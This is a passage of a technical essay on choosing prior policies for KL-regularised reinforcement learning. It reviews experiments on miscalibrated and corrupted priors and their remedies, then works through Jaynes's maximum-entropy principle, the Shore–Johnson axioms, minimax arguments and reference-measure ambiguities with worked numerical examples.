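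These comparisons do not show whether the Gaussian process helped because it estimated uncertainty better or because it predicted the right action better. To separate the two, Rudner and colleagues gave several priors the Gaussian process's mean and varied only how they estimated uncertainty. On the door task, the success rate reached nearly 100 per cent with the Gaussian process's variance. With neural-network estimates, including those from ensembles, it peaked at no more than 20 per cent and then fell. This is strong evidence that the uncertainty estimate was decisive on that task. The problem was less severe on HalfCheetah, where the neural-network methods were competitive when they had all 15 demonstrations.

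Setting a minimum variance is simpler but not enough. The priors that failed in that test already had a minimum of about 0.01. A minimum keeps the penalty from growing without bound, but the penalty still pulls the agent towards a bad action. In the earlier example, the divergence is 4.5 even at the minimum. A high minimum would weaken the pull in unfamiliar states, but it would also discard useful guidance where the demonstrations are dense. The agent needs a variance that rises with distance from the data, which a fixed minimum cannot provide.

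Rudner and colleagues also tried a Laplace distribution, which gives more probability to extreme actions. Agents with this prior did slightly better than agents with no prior in one locomotion task, but learned nothing useful on the two hand tasks. Rewarding entropy when fitting the prior made the collapse milder, but the variance was still higher near the demonstrations than away from them.

### Errors tied to particular states

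A prior can also be wrong in only a few states. Centa and Preux (2022), in *Soft Action Priors*, compared such errors with random noise in 1,000 randomly generated 20×20 gridworlds. For each gridworld, they trained a Q-learning agent and used its policy as the prior. They then corrupted the prior by swapping in an adversarial policy that favoured the actions with the lowest estimated values. The swap either happened with a fixed probability at each step or was permanent in 3, 5 or 10 states, mostly near the best route. A trained agent's route was about 10 steps long, so a few bad states could cover much of it.

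The learning agents received the log-prior reward, log ρ(a|s), but not the entropy bonus that would make it a full KL penalty. The adaptive version multiplies this reward by a learned weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the state. The program adjusts the weight to reduce errors in the agent's value estimates, which lowers the weight in states where the prior's feedback does not match the original task's rewards.

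The table gives the change in the area under the learning curve compared with an agent with no prior, averaged over the middle half of the gridworlds.

| Prior | Fixed weight | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | +3.6% | +2.8% |
| 15% random noise | +1.1% | +1.0% |
| 30% random noise | −3.8% | −1.1% |
| 50% random noise | −14.4% | −5.9% |
| 3 wrong states | −7.4% | −1.1% |
| 5 wrong states | −10.8% | −4.6% |
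| 10 wrong states | −26.9% | −9.0% |

The possible losses are much larger than the possible gains. A prior that was wrong in ten states did more harm than one that was adversarial half the time, probably because the second still gives some good advice in every state, while the first never does in its wrong states. Learned weights removed more than half of most losses but did not make the corrupted priors useful. With three wrong states, the adaptive methods' averages are slightly negative, with confidence intervals that exclude zero, although Centa and Preux write that these methods still beat the agent without a prior.

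The weights on the prior fell more in states where it was wrong than in the others, but the difference was not very large. All weights started at 0.5. With ten wrong states, they ended at an average of 0.31 in those states and 0.46 in the others. With three wrong states, the averages were 0.30 and 0.43. Part of the improvement may therefore come from trusting the prior less everywhere, which a designer could achieve with a smaller fixed weight.

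Centa and Preux then tested five MuJoCo robots with 20 training runs each, using the best of their ordinary trained agents as the prior. The plain log-prior reward did no better than random behaviour, so they used a variant that also pulls the policy directly towards the prior. With a fixed weight, this variant made no progress on two robots, and its performance tended to decline after an early rise. With learned weights, it outperformed agents without a prior on four of the five robots. The fixed weight also made policies much less random. It lowered entropy by an average of 6.7 on Hopper, compared with 2.3 for learned weights, and by 14 on Walker2d, compared with 2.2.

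The fixed weight did well on Humanoid, but Centa and Preux traced this to the task's penalty for large movements, which less random policies avoid. When they cut the penalty to a hundredth of its original size, the fixed weight did worse than every other method. The priors in these tests also had the same variance in every state, so they could not represent greater uncertainty in unfamiliar ones. The false certainty that Rudner and colleagues describe may therefore have contributed to the failures.

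In a long task, some errors in a prior policy hinder learning much more than others. In Kadkol and Wong (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, a language model writes a program that fetches a key, unlocks a door and picks up a box in the next room. Kadkol and Wong replaced one or two of the program's skills with random actions and used the altered program to guide a learning agent. Replacing the skill for picking up the key or opening the door made little difference, because an agent next to a key soon picks it up by chance. Replacing the skill for walking to the box cut the program's own return to about 0.2, and the agent needed most of its training to recover. It still did better than an agent without guidance, which learned almost nothing.

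The way the agent used the advice also mattered. When Kadkol and Wong trained the agent's initial action values on the program's moves, returns started high, fell to nearly zero between 500,000 and 1 million steps, and had recovered to only 0.4 to 0.7 after 2 million steps in most cases with one faulty skill. When they instead gave every action in a state the same initial value, based on how well an imitation of the program did from that state, most of these agents reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps. With tabular values, this second method would be equivalent to potential-based reward shaping. Returns under the first method also collapsed when the advice was nearly perfect, so wrong advice cannot be the only cause.

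### When several policies give advice

Combining several sources of advice can make good advice useless. In *Flexible Attention-Based Multi-Policy Fusion for Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chiu, Tuan and colleagues studied agents that mix their own policy with simple hand-written ones, such as "pick up a key". The agent learns how much weight to give each policy in each state and also earns an entropy bonus.

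The entropy bonus is largest for the most random policy. Suppose a hand-written rule goes east with probability 0.97 and the agent's own untrained policy is uniform. The entropy is 0.17 if the agent follows the rule, 1.10 if it mixes the two equally and 1.39 if it ignores the rule. The agent therefore earns the largest bonus by ignoring the rule, even before it has learned whether the rule is good. Chiu and colleagues call this *entropy imbalance*. Since an entropy bonus is equivalent to a penalty for departing from a uniform prior, the agent in effect has two conflicting priors.

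According to their proposition, the weight of a policy much more uniform than the others approaches 1 when the agent maximises entropy. This does not hold for every set of rules. For example, four rules that each favour a different move can average out to a uniform distribution without any contribution from the agent's own policy. The problem arises when the rules broadly agree, which is also when they are likely to be most useful.

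With continuous actions, the bonus for a wide spread of actions can even drive the agent's policy away from the prior policy, because the variance of their mixture grows as their means move apart. If the two policies have equal weight and a variance of 0.01 each, the mixture has a variance of 0.02 when their means are 0.2 apart and 0.26 when they are 1 apart. On two tasks with a simulated robot arm, agents with this problem did worse than agents without a prior policy.

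Chiu and colleagues correct this problem by letting the agent flatten each rule's probabilities before mixing them. For continuous actions, they change the probability calculation so that distance between the means no longer increases the measured spread. Both changes helped in their tests, although the researchers acknowledge that many irrelevant rules can still slow learning.

### What each remedy requires

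*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) argues that nobody can fully know where a prior is valid, so any decision about how far to rely on one may be wrong. The remedies for a wrong prior differ in what the designer must know to use them.

| Remedy | What the designer has to know | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raise β | How quickly the agent's estimates improve | Late first trials; correct advice fades too |
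| Mix in a uniform distribution | Roughly how often the prior is wrong | Wrong advice keeps some influence |
| Learn a weight for each state | How fast to adjust the weights | States the agent has rarely visited |
| Calibrate the uncertainty | Which states are similar enough to share advice | Consistent errors in the demonstrations |

One can raise β without knowing where the errors are. *ANCHOR* (2026) applies this remedy to policies pretrained on recorded data, starting online training with a strong KL penalty and weakening it later. On three tasks, a larger initial penalty kept the agent closer to the pretrained policy at first, and the difference shrank as training went on. This confirms that the schedule controls the prior's influence, but it doesn't show how well the schedule works when the prior is wrong.

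Mixing a uniform distribution into the prior guards against an incorrect prior from the start. With a weight of 0.2 on the uniform distribution, north's prior probability rises from 0.02 to 0.066. The expected wait for a first trial falls from 50 visits to 15, and the break-even advantage falls from 2.79/β to 1.55/β. If the original prior was right, the mixture adds at most 0.22/β to the penalty on each step. The mixture also gives every move a prior probability of at least 0.05, so the penalty for always choosing one move cannot exceed 3.0/β, even if the original prior gave that move zero probability.

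Mixing in a uniform distribution should also limit the damage from a Gaussian whose variance is too small. If actions run from −1 to 1 and the uniform distribution has a weight of 0.1, the divergence in the earlier example stays below about 3.9 however small the Gaussian's variance becomes. Neither Rudner and colleagues nor Centa and Preux tested such a mixture. Kadkol and Wong used a related mixture, but only for exploration. At the start of training, their agent acts at random on a quarter of its steps, follows the advice on another quarter and uses its own estimates on the rest. Both kinds of exploration become rarer during training.

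Learned weights require the least knowledge about the prior, but they work only after the agent has gathered evidence. In states the agent rarely visits, the weight stays near its starting value. The best adjustment speed also differed between the MuJoCo tasks, so the designer has to tune it.

Calibrated uncertainty works before the agent receives any reward, provided the designer can specify which states are similar. Rudner and colleagues chose one kernel for the locomotion tasks and a less smooth one for the hand. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) also uses uncertainty, combining a fixed policy with a prior for a new goal and weighting each by its precision (one over its variance). When the experimenters degraded the prior, this combination stayed close to the fixed policy, while adding the prior's influence without this weighting, or following the prior alone, led to collapse.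 Even with a reliable prior, the combination helped in some settings, made no difference in others and did harm in the rest.

Uncertainty estimates based on the amount of data cannot detect errors in the data. If every demonstrator makes the same mistake in the same state, a Gaussian process will predict that mistake with low uncertainty. Learned weights could eventually correct it, because they depend on the rewards the agent receives.

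## Choosing the prior by maximum entropy

These remedies all start from an existing prior and limit the damage its errors can do. Fox and colleagues address the earlier step of choosing the prior, and their advice relies on Jaynes. Jaynes worked out an exact procedure for turning certain kinds of knowledge into a single distribution, and gave reasons for trusting the result. Fox and colleagues do not explain why these reasons, which concern what to believe, should also apply to a policy, which is a way of behaving.

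### Jaynes's principle

The principle came out of statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that predicts the properties of matter from the statistics of its particles. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) argued that statistical mechanics is a form of reasoning from incomplete information. Physicists already had a quantity called entropy, and Claude Shannon had since introduced one to measure information. According to *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, a commentary on the 1957 paper, Jaynes showed that both follow from the same logic. Someone who knows only a few averages should choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, which Jaynes called "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Jaynes added that the resulting estimates are the best the information allows, whether or not they agree with experiment, but a designer who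 wants an agent to learn quickly also has to care about the outcome.

*Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) extended the maximum entropy principle to prior probabilities in general. It starts from the requirement that, for consistency, people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. Two designers who know the same facts about a gridworld should therefore choose the same prior, even if their hunches differ.

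The procedure accepts only *testable* information. Information is testable if we can definitely determine whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. One of Jaynes's examples is that a parameter has at least a 90 per cent probability of exceeding 10. An example of untestable information is that a man named Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the parameter might exceed 100. This may be relevant to anyone who respects Jones's judgement, but no known method can turn it into probabilities.

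"Walking into the wall is usually harmful" is not testable until somebody attaches a number to it. In the four-move cell, an upper limit on the probability of north changes the prior only if the limit is below 0.25. The uniform distribution gives each move a probability of 0.25 and has the greatest entropy of all, so it remains the answer if the designer says only that north should have a probability of at most 0.5, or that north should be no more probable than any other move.

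*Discrete prior probabilities* (2003), a chapter of Jaynes's textbook *Probability Theory*, presents the maximum entropy principle as a way to extend the abilities of an imaginary reasoning robot. The robot can already assign equal probabilities when the evidence favours no possibility. But prior information often gives a reason to prefer one possibility without ruling out the others. A soft prior expresses this kind of information about actions. Fox and colleagues cite this textbook.

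### From constraints to probabilities

Suppose the designer gives each action a harm score h(a) and knows that the average score should be m. The task is to find the probabilities ρ(a) that maximise the entropy −Σ ρ(a)·log ρ(a) while adding up to 1 and giving an average score of m. The method of Lagrange multipliers handles both conditions by adding a term for each to the quantity to be maximised:

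−Σ ρ(a)·log ρ(a) − ν·(Σ ρ(a) − 1) − λ·(Σ ρ(a)·h(a) − m).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each ρ(a) is zero:

−log ρ(a) − 1 − ν − λ·h(a) = 0.

Solving for ρ(a) and choosing ν so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

ρ(a) = exp(−λ·h(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−λ·h(a)).

We choose the remaining multiplier, λ, so that the average equals m. Entropy is concave, so this solution is the only maximum. If several averages are known, the exponent has one term for each.

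The soft prior of the running example is the simplest case. Let h be 1 for north and 0 for the other moves, so that the average score is the probability of north, and let m be 0.02. The formula then gives each of the other three moves a probability of about 0.327, and λ is log(0.327/0.02), or 2.79. The earlier break-even advantage of 2.79/β is therefore λ/β.

Scores can also grade actions by severity. Take four actions with harm scores of 0, 0, 1 and 3, and let the average score be at most 0.2. A uniform prior would have an average of 1, so the limit matters. Writing x for exp(−λ), the condition is

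(x + 3x³) / (2 + x + x³) = 0.2,

which gives x ≈ 0.35 and λ ≈ 1.05. The first row of the table shows the resulting prior. The other two rows also have an average harm of 0.2 but a lower entropy.

| Prior | Harm 0 | Harm 0 | Harm 1 | Harm 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.418 | 0.418 | 0.146 | 0.018 | 1.082 |
| Never harm 3 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0 | 1.055 |
| Never harm 1 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.892 |

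Each extra point of harm multiplies an action's probability by 0.35, but no finite score brings it to zero. An action has zero probability only if the information requires it, for example if the average harm must be exactly 0.

Under a KL penalty, this prior penalizes actions in proportion to their harm. The log-prior reward is (1/β)·log ρ(a), which for this prior equals −(λ/β)·h(a) minus a constant. At β = 2, each point of harm lowers the reward by 0.52, so the agent prefers the worst action to a harmless one only if its reward before this penalty is at least 1.57 higher. The limit of 0.2 applies to the prior, and the learned policy can exceed it.

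The learned policy comes from nearly the same calculation as a maximum-entropy prior, but with the agent's own estimates of reward in place of the designer's knowledge. Minimising the KL divergence from ρ while holding the expected action value at a chosen level gives π(a|s) proportional to ρ(a|s)·exp(βQ(s,a)), where β is the Lagrange multiplier.

Jaynes points out two convenient properties of the method. First, redundant information has no effect. If the designer adds a rule that the worst action should have a probability of at most 0.05, the distribution stays the same, because that action's probability is already 0.018. Second, no distribution satisfies contradictory constraints. If the designer instead requires the worst action to have a probability of at least 0.1, the average harm is at least 0.3, which exceeds the limit of 0.2. A designer who collects rules from several experts would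 therefore find out if the rules contradict each other.

### Counting the possible sequences

Why maximise entropy and not some other measure of evenness? One of Jaynes's answers comes from counting. Suppose an experiment has n possible outcomes and somebody repeats it M times. There are n^M possible sequences of results. The number of sequences in which outcome i occurs m_i times is

W = M! / (m_1!·m_2!·…·m_n!).

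As M grows, (1/M)·log W approaches the entropy of the frequencies m_i/M. Therefore, among the frequencies that agree with the information, those that can arise in the most ways are the maximum-entropy probabilities.

Suppose exactly two of 100 moves in the cell are north. The other 98 can be split almost evenly, as 33, 33 and 32, in about 4 × 10³¹ times as many ways as they can be split into 90, 4 and 4. This ratio grows with the number of moves M, roughly as exp(M·(H − H′)), where H is the entropy of the nearly even split and H′ that of the uneven one.

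A real experiment is overwhelmingly likely to produce the maximum-entropy frequencies only if the information used to predict them includes every constraint that operates in the experiment. Jaynes imagines two people, Mr. A and Mr. B, who watch the same experiment. Mr. B knows one more average than Mr. A, so they arrive at different distributions, which cannot both be right. If the observed frequencies keep disagreeing with the prediction, some constraint is missing.

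Jaynes considers such failures the most useful results. In his example, physicists knew by 1900 that the distribution with the greatest entropy for a given average energy predicted the wrong heat capacities. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, which became part of quantum theory.

A designer can use the principle in the same way. Suppose the designer of the cell starts from the soft prior, then finds that east was the best move on 60 per cent of steps, rather than the 33 per cent the prior predicted. The designer had therefore left out a relevant fact, probably that the goal lies to the east. Adding the 60 per cent figure as a constraint gives probabilities of 0.02 for north, 0.60 for east and 0.19 each for south and west, and the entropy falls from 1.175 to 1.016.

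### The consistency axioms

In 1968 Jaynes thought it likely that somebody could now prove entropy to be the only suitable quantity to maximise. Twelve years later, Shore and Johnson (1980) supplied a proof that does not depend on counting, or on any idea of what entropy measures. They asked what rule for choosing a distribution would never give two answers to the same problem, and wrote down four axioms:

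- *Uniqueness*: the rule gives a single answer.
- *Invariance*: the answer doesn't depend on the coordinates or labels used to describe the problem.
- *System independence*: given separate information about two independent systems, treating them separately or together leads to the same answer.
- *Subset independence*: information about one group of outcomes doesn't change the relative probabilities inside another group.

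Shore and Johnson proved that, when the information consists of expected values, the maximum-entropy distribution is the only one that satisfies these axioms. Maximising any other function leads to contradictions unless that function always has its maximum at the same distribution as entropy. They also proved that someone who starts from a non-uniform distribution should choose the distribution that meets the new constraints with the smallest KL divergence from the starting one.

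The axioms rule out choosing the prior that minimizes the sum of squared probabilities, Σ ρ(a)², which also measures how uneven a distribution is. For a single cell with north fixed at 0.02, this rule gives the soft prior, as maximum entropy does. But it violates system independence when the designer treats two unrelated cells together, each with the same constraint. Maximum entropy gives a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 to walking into the wall in both cells, while the sum-of-squares rule gives that combination a probability of zero, although nothing the designer knows connects the two cells.

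In the harm-score example, the same rule gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, as shown in the second row of the table. It excludes the worst action entirely, even though the constraint only limits average harm. Maximum entropy avoids that mistake, so it suits the advice to encode "nothing more" than the designer knows.

System independence also allows a designer to choose the prior one state at a time, as long as the designer's knowledge is about individual states. Separate distributions for each state cannot represent the knowledge that the best moves in different states are related.

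### Beliefs and behaviour

Both justifications concern probabilities of propositions. In one of Jaynes's examples, an impurity atom sits at one of several positions in a crystal. X-ray experiments have shown a moderate preference for some positions, and Jaynes uses maximum entropy to turn the measured average into probabilities for propositions such as "the atom is at position 5". Exactly one of these propositions is true. In decision problems, too, he assigns probabilities to the unknown state of the world and then works out the best decision.

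A prior policy assigns probabilities directly to decisions. A decision such as "north" is not true or false, so it is unclear what information its probability of 0.02 is supposed to summarise. Centa and Preux, who tested corrupted priors in random gridworlds, hold that an action prior is not a Bayesian prior. Unlike a Bayesian prior, a prior policy with a fixed β also does not lose influence as data accumulates.

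Maximum entropy can be used to choose a prior policy if ρ(a|s) is the designer's probability that a is the best action in state s. "North is the best move here" is a proposition, and exactly one such proposition is true in each state if a rule settles ties. If the designer of the cell knows that passing carts make waiting the best move on 2 per cent of steps, but not which steps, then the probability that waiting is best on any given step is 0.02. Maximum entropy then determines the probabilities of the other moves.

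Some constraints don't express information about the best action. An average harm of 0.2 does if the designer has found that the best actions in similar tasks had that average. If 0.2 is only the amount of harm the designer will tolerate, it is a requirement on behaviour. Jaynes's formula still produces a distribution in that case, but it describes the most random behaviour within the limit and no longer represents anyone's knowledge.

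Levine's warning against reading the prior as the probability that an action is optimal still applies. The KL objective doesn't require this reading, so a designer who adopts it needs a reason to think that beliefs about the best action make a good default policy.

### The lowest worst-case cost

Game theory provides one such reason. Suppose an agent has finished learning and always takes the best action a*. Its information cost is then log 1/ρ(a*), so a designer who wants this cost to be low should give a* a high prior probability. The designer doesn't know a*, only some facts about how often each action is best. If q(a) is the true frequency with which action a is best, the expected cost is

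Σ q(a)·log(1/ρ(a)).

The designer can choose the prior that minimizes this quantity in the worst case, meaning for the least favourable q that agrees with the facts. *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the solution to problems of this kind is the distribution with the greatest entropy.

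The proof is short when the constraint fixes the mean of h(a) at a known value m. The maximum-entropy prior ρ satisfies log(1/ρ(a)) = log Z + λ·h(a). The average of this over q is the cross-entropy, and for every q that satisfies the constraint it equals log Z + λm, which is the entropy of ρ. For any other prior ρ′, the cross-entropy when q equals ρ is the entropy of ρ plus the KL divergence of ρ from ρ′. This divergence is positive, so every other prior has a worse worst case. If the constraint sets only an upper limit m on the mean, λ is not negative, so the cross-entropy for the maximum-entropy prior is at most the entropy of ρ.

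The table applies this to the cell, where north is the best move 2 per cent of the time. The columns differ in which move is best the rest of the time. Entries are in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. The lopsided prior gives probability 0.90 to east, 0.04 each to south and west, and 0.02 to north.

| Prior | Otherwise east | Otherwise an even split | Otherwise south |
|---|---|---|---|
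| Uniform | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Soft prior, north 0.02 | 1.175 | 1.175 | 1.175 |
| North 0.0001, others equal | 1.261 | 1.261 | 1.261 |
| Lopsided | 0.182 | 2.216 | 3.233 |
| Hard mask on north | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The lopsided prior has by far the smallest penalty if east is best, but the largest finite penalty if south is best. A designer with real evidence for east should add it as a constraint. Without such evidence, the soft prior is the safest choice because it has the smallest worst-case penalty.

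The guarantee depends on north being best 2 per cent of the time, but it tolerates some error. The soft prior has a lower penalty than the uniform one as long as north is best less than about 9.6 per cent of the time. For the prior that gives north 0.0001, the limit is about 3.5 per cent. A designer who doubts the 2 per cent figure can mix the soft prior with a uniform distribution, giving the uniform distribution a weight of 0.2. This extends the limit to about 14 per cent and, if the figure is correct, raises the penalty only slightly, to 1.198.

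This argument fills much of the gap in the advice of Fox and colleagues, because it gives a reason to choose the prior that represents all the designer's knowledge and nothing more. But it is a derivation about information cost, not an experiment, and it doesn't show how soon an agent will find the best action or how noisy its estimates will be along the way. At a fixed β, a lower expected information cost does lower the upper bound on lost return, but the actual loss may still be smallest under another prior.

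A single decision shows this. Suppose the best move is worth 1 and the others 0, north is best 2 per cent of the time, and the agent has already learned the true values. The prior gives north some probability and divides the rest equally among the other three moves. The table gives the average reward the agent loses by following its soft policy.

| Prior probability of north | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
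| 0 (hard mask) | 0.229 | 0.033 |
| 0.02 | 0.231 | 0.018 |
| 0.07 | 0.240 | 0.016 |
| 0.25 (uniform) | 0.289 | 0.020 |

At β = 2, the mask loses the least reward because the agent follows its prior closely, so probability given to north is mostly wasted. At β = 5, the best choice is about 0.07, because the agent easily overrides a low prior for the common moves but has trouble overriding a very low one for north. The maximum-entropy value of 0.02 is slightly worse than the best choice in both columns. This is consistent with Grünwald and Dawid's result, which covers many kinds of loss, each with its own version of entropy. Shannon's entropy is the right one when the loss is the information cost.

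### A maximum-entropy prior from demonstrations

A prior over tasks avoids the problem of assigning probabilities to behaviour, since "this is the task" is an ordinary proposition. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2024) uses maximum entropy to choose such a prior. Its algorithm, ExPerior (Experts-as-Priors), learns from experts who knew something that the data leaves out. In the paper's example, a teacher adapts lessons to each student's learning style, but the data contains only the student's grades, background and lessons. Copying the average lesson would suit few students, while ignoring the data would require a lot of trial and error.

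ExPerior treats the missing fact as an unknown task c and builds a probability distribution μ over the possible tasks. It assumes that experts choose actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where Q is the action value for the true task. This is the soft policy with a uniform prior, except that β here measures the experts' skill. ExPerior can therefore calculate the probability of the recorded demonstrations under any μ, and it keeps the distributions that fit them to within a set tolerance.

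Usually many distributions fit the demonstrations, even with a tolerance of zero. ExPerior chooses the one with the smallest KL divergence from an uninformative starting distribution, which is the maximum-entropy choice when the starting distribution is uniform. The solution again has the exponential form. A task's probability grows with the exponential of a weighted sum of the demonstrations' likelihoods under that task. In practice, Balazadeh and colleagues tune a parameter of the solution instead of setting the tolerance directly.

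The agent then learns by *posterior sampling*. At the start of each episode, it draws a task from its current distribution and acts as if that task were the real one. Afterwards it updates the distribution with the rewards it received.

Balazadeh and colleagues first tested ExPerior on bandits, problems with a single state in which each action, or arm, gives a reward with an unknown probability. They generated 256 families of problems and gave the agent 500 expert choices from each. With ten arms and 1,500 episodes, ExPerior performed closest to an agent that knew the true distribution of tasks. It outperformed agents that ignored the experts' choices, agents that only imitated them, and a method that assigned optimistic rewards to them.

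The total reward lost during learning rose almost linearly with the entropy of the best action, which measures how much the best arm varied from task to task. That entropy is also the lowest average number of nats that any prior over actions could require to specify the best action. The result therefore gives some support for a connection between how much information the best action requires and how slowly it is learned. But the comparison is between families of problems, so it doesn't show that choosing a prior that requires fewer nats would speed up learning in any one of them.

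The other test was Deep Sea, a 30×30 grid in which the agent moves down one row per step and chooses only between left and right. It receives almost no guidance until it reaches the goal in the bottom row. Balazadeh and colleagues hid the goal's column from the agent and supplied 1,000 demonstrations. Exact posterior sampling was impractical with neural networks, so they trained a group of networks and used the maximum-entropy prior only to set their initial action values, which further experience could override.

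Over 2,000 episodes, ExPerior earned more reward than both competitors for all four distributions of the goal's position. Its lead over the same kind of agent without demonstrations was largest when the goal was always in the corner, and shrank as the position became more varied. This is expected, since demonstrations of reaching many different goals provide little information about the current one.

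A prior over tasks can also represent knowledge that a prior policy cannot. Suppose that in a corridor of five cells, the best move is equally likely to be left in every cell or right in every cell. Each move then has a 0.5 probability of being best in any given cell, so a prior policy built from these probabilities is uniform. An agent that follows this policy makes five correct moves in a row with probability 1/32, while an agent that first picks one of the two tasks and then acts accordingly does so with probability 1/2.

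Neither test shows how much maximum entropy contributed. Several distributions over tasks would have fitted the same demonstrations, and Balazadeh and colleagues did not compare the maximum-entropy one with any of the others. Their results show that a prior built from relevant demonstrations can speed up learning, but another prior that fitted the demonstrations might have sped it up just as much.

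## What the maximum-entropy principle leaves undecided

Maximum entropy produces a single distribution only after the designer has listed the possibilities and put the relevant knowledge into numbers. Two designers who know the same facts can list the same possibilities differently and arrive at different priors. Philosophers have also argued since the 1970s about whether the principle uses these numbers correctly.

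### The same actions under different names

Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the designer knows nothing about either direction. A uniform prior over directions gives left a probability of 1/2. If the program's list of actions contains three commands that move the agent left and one that moves it right, a uniform prior over commands gives left 3/4. With a KL penalty, right must be better by log(3)/β, or about 0.55 at β = 2, before the agent goes right as often as left. This preference comes from the way somebody wrote the list, since the designer had no reason to favour left.

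Such copies are common. In the gridworld of Fox and colleagues, every blocked move is a copy of staying put. Next to a straight wall, three of the eight moves are blocked, so a uniform prior over the nine listed actions gives staying put a probability of 4/9, while a uniform prior over the six distinct results gives it 1/6. In a corner, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/4. Deleting the blocked moves therefore changes the uniform prior over actions, even though the agent keeps all its options.

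Shore and Johnson's invariance axiom doesn't prevent this. It requires the answer to stay the same when the designer renames the actions one for one, and splitting one action into three is not a renaming. The designer can instead start from a base distribution in which the three copies of left share the weight of one action, then choose the prior with the smallest KL divergence from that base. This requires deciding which actions count as the same. Two commands are exact copies in a state if they bring the same reward and lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, but the designer often cannot check this before the agent has tried them.

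### Angles and curvatures

With continuous actions, every action has countless near copies. Jaynes acknowledged in 1968 that the usual formula for entropy fails here, because −∫ p(x)·log p(x) dx changes when x is measured on a different scale. To find a replacement, imagine n separate points packed along the x-axis with density n·m(x), where m(x) integrates to 1. A point at x then has a probability of about p(x)/(n·m(x)), and the ordinary entropy of the points is approximately

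log n − ∫ p(x)·log( p(x)/m(x) ) dx.

The first term is the same for every p, so the designer maximises the second. The function m is called the *reference measure*. If the designer knows only the range of x, the solution is p = m, so choosing m means choosing the prior for complete ignorance. If the designer also knows the average of a harm score h(x), p is proportional to m(x)·exp(−λ·h(x)).

For example, a small vehicle may have a front wheel that can turn up to 60 degrees either way. The curvature of its path, which is one over the turning radius, equals tan(δ)/L, where δ is the wheel angle and L is the distance between the axles. A prior uniform over δ gives angles within 30 degrees of straight ahead a probability of 1/2. A prior uniform over curvature gives them a probability of tan(30°)/tan(60°), or 1/3. The first prior also weights driving straight, relative to turning as sharply as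 possible, four times as heavily as the second does. Under the KL penalty, this has the same effect as adding 1.39/β to the reward for driving straight.

Once the designer has fixed a prior, switching between angle and curvature doesn't affect the KL divergence, because the change multiplies the policy's density and the prior's density by the same factor. The switch does change an entropy bonus, so an agent rewarded for entropy measured in curvature has a stronger incentive to turn sharply than one rewarded for entropy measured in angle, even though the vehicle and the task are the same.

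### When symmetry can choose the measure

Jaynes's answer was to look for changes that leave the problem the same as far as the designer knows. Since people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, the prior must not be affected by such a change. In one of Jaynes's examples, two observers estimate the rate of some random event with clocks that run at different speeds. If one clock makes every rate appear q times as large and neither observer knows anything about the time scale, both should use the same function f, which must satisfy

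f(x) = q·f(qx)

for every q. The solution is f(x) proportional to 1/x, which spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of the rate. Jaynes called this the method of *transformation groups*.

Some control problems have a symmetry of this kind. For example, a robot may have to choose how hard to grip objects of unknown size and weight. If the designer considers the problem equivalent when all forces are ten times as large, the prior over force should be proportional to 1/x. For grips between 1 and 100 newtons, this prior gives forces below 10 newtons a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/11 under a uniform prior. A round robot on an open floor with a goal in an unknown direction faces an equivalent problem after any rotation, so its prior over headings should be uniform.

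The symmetry has to hold for everything the designer knows about the task, including the rewards, the way the world responds and the limits on the actions. One wall with a known position breaks the rotation symmetry. Strictly speaking, limits on the gripping force also break the scale symmetry, but Jaynes argued that the result still holds within the range over which the designer is ignorant. He also pointed out that a symmetry may fix only part of the prior. For example, the steered vehicle has only a mirror symmetry between left and right, which makes 20 degrees left as likely as 20 degrees right but doesn't determine how likely 20 degrees is compared with 40.

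Critics doubt that symmetry can settle even the standard puzzle, Bertrand's paradox. If someone draws a chord of a circle at random, the chance that it is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on the method of drawing. Jaynes argued that the puzzle has one answer because its wording doesn't specify the circle's exact position, so moving the circle slightly must not change the result. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) replies that the answer still depends on how the chords are selected, and describes a simple experiment that supports a different solution, also derived from symmetry. An agent's designer does know that it selects actions through the commands the vehicle accepts. But engineers usually choose those commands to suit the motor, which is a weak reason to treat them all as equally likely to be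 right.

### Steps or whole paths

Even when the moves are few and clearly different, the maximum-entropy principle leaves open whether to maximize entropy over the moves at each step or over whole paths. Suppose the agent first goes left or right. Going left ends the episode, while going right leads to one more choice between two moves. A prior that is uniform at each step gives the three paths probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Their entropy is 1.040 nats, less than the 1.099 nats of a prior that gives each path 1/3. The prior that is uniform over paths gives going right a probability of 2/3, because two of the three paths start that way.

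This difference can become extreme. If going right leads to ten successive two-way choices, there are 1,024 paths on the right and one on the left. An agent that follows the step prior still goes left half the time, while one that follows the path prior goes left once in 1,025 episodes, so a prior meant to express ignorance nearly masks the left move.

The priors also differ in the information cost of settling on one path. Without discounting, this cost is 6.93 for every path under the path prior. Under the step prior, it is 0.69 for the path on the left and 7.62 for any path on the right. The path prior is therefore the minimax choice for a designer who has no idea which path is best, while the step prior is the better choice for one who thinks the best first move is equally likely to be left or right.

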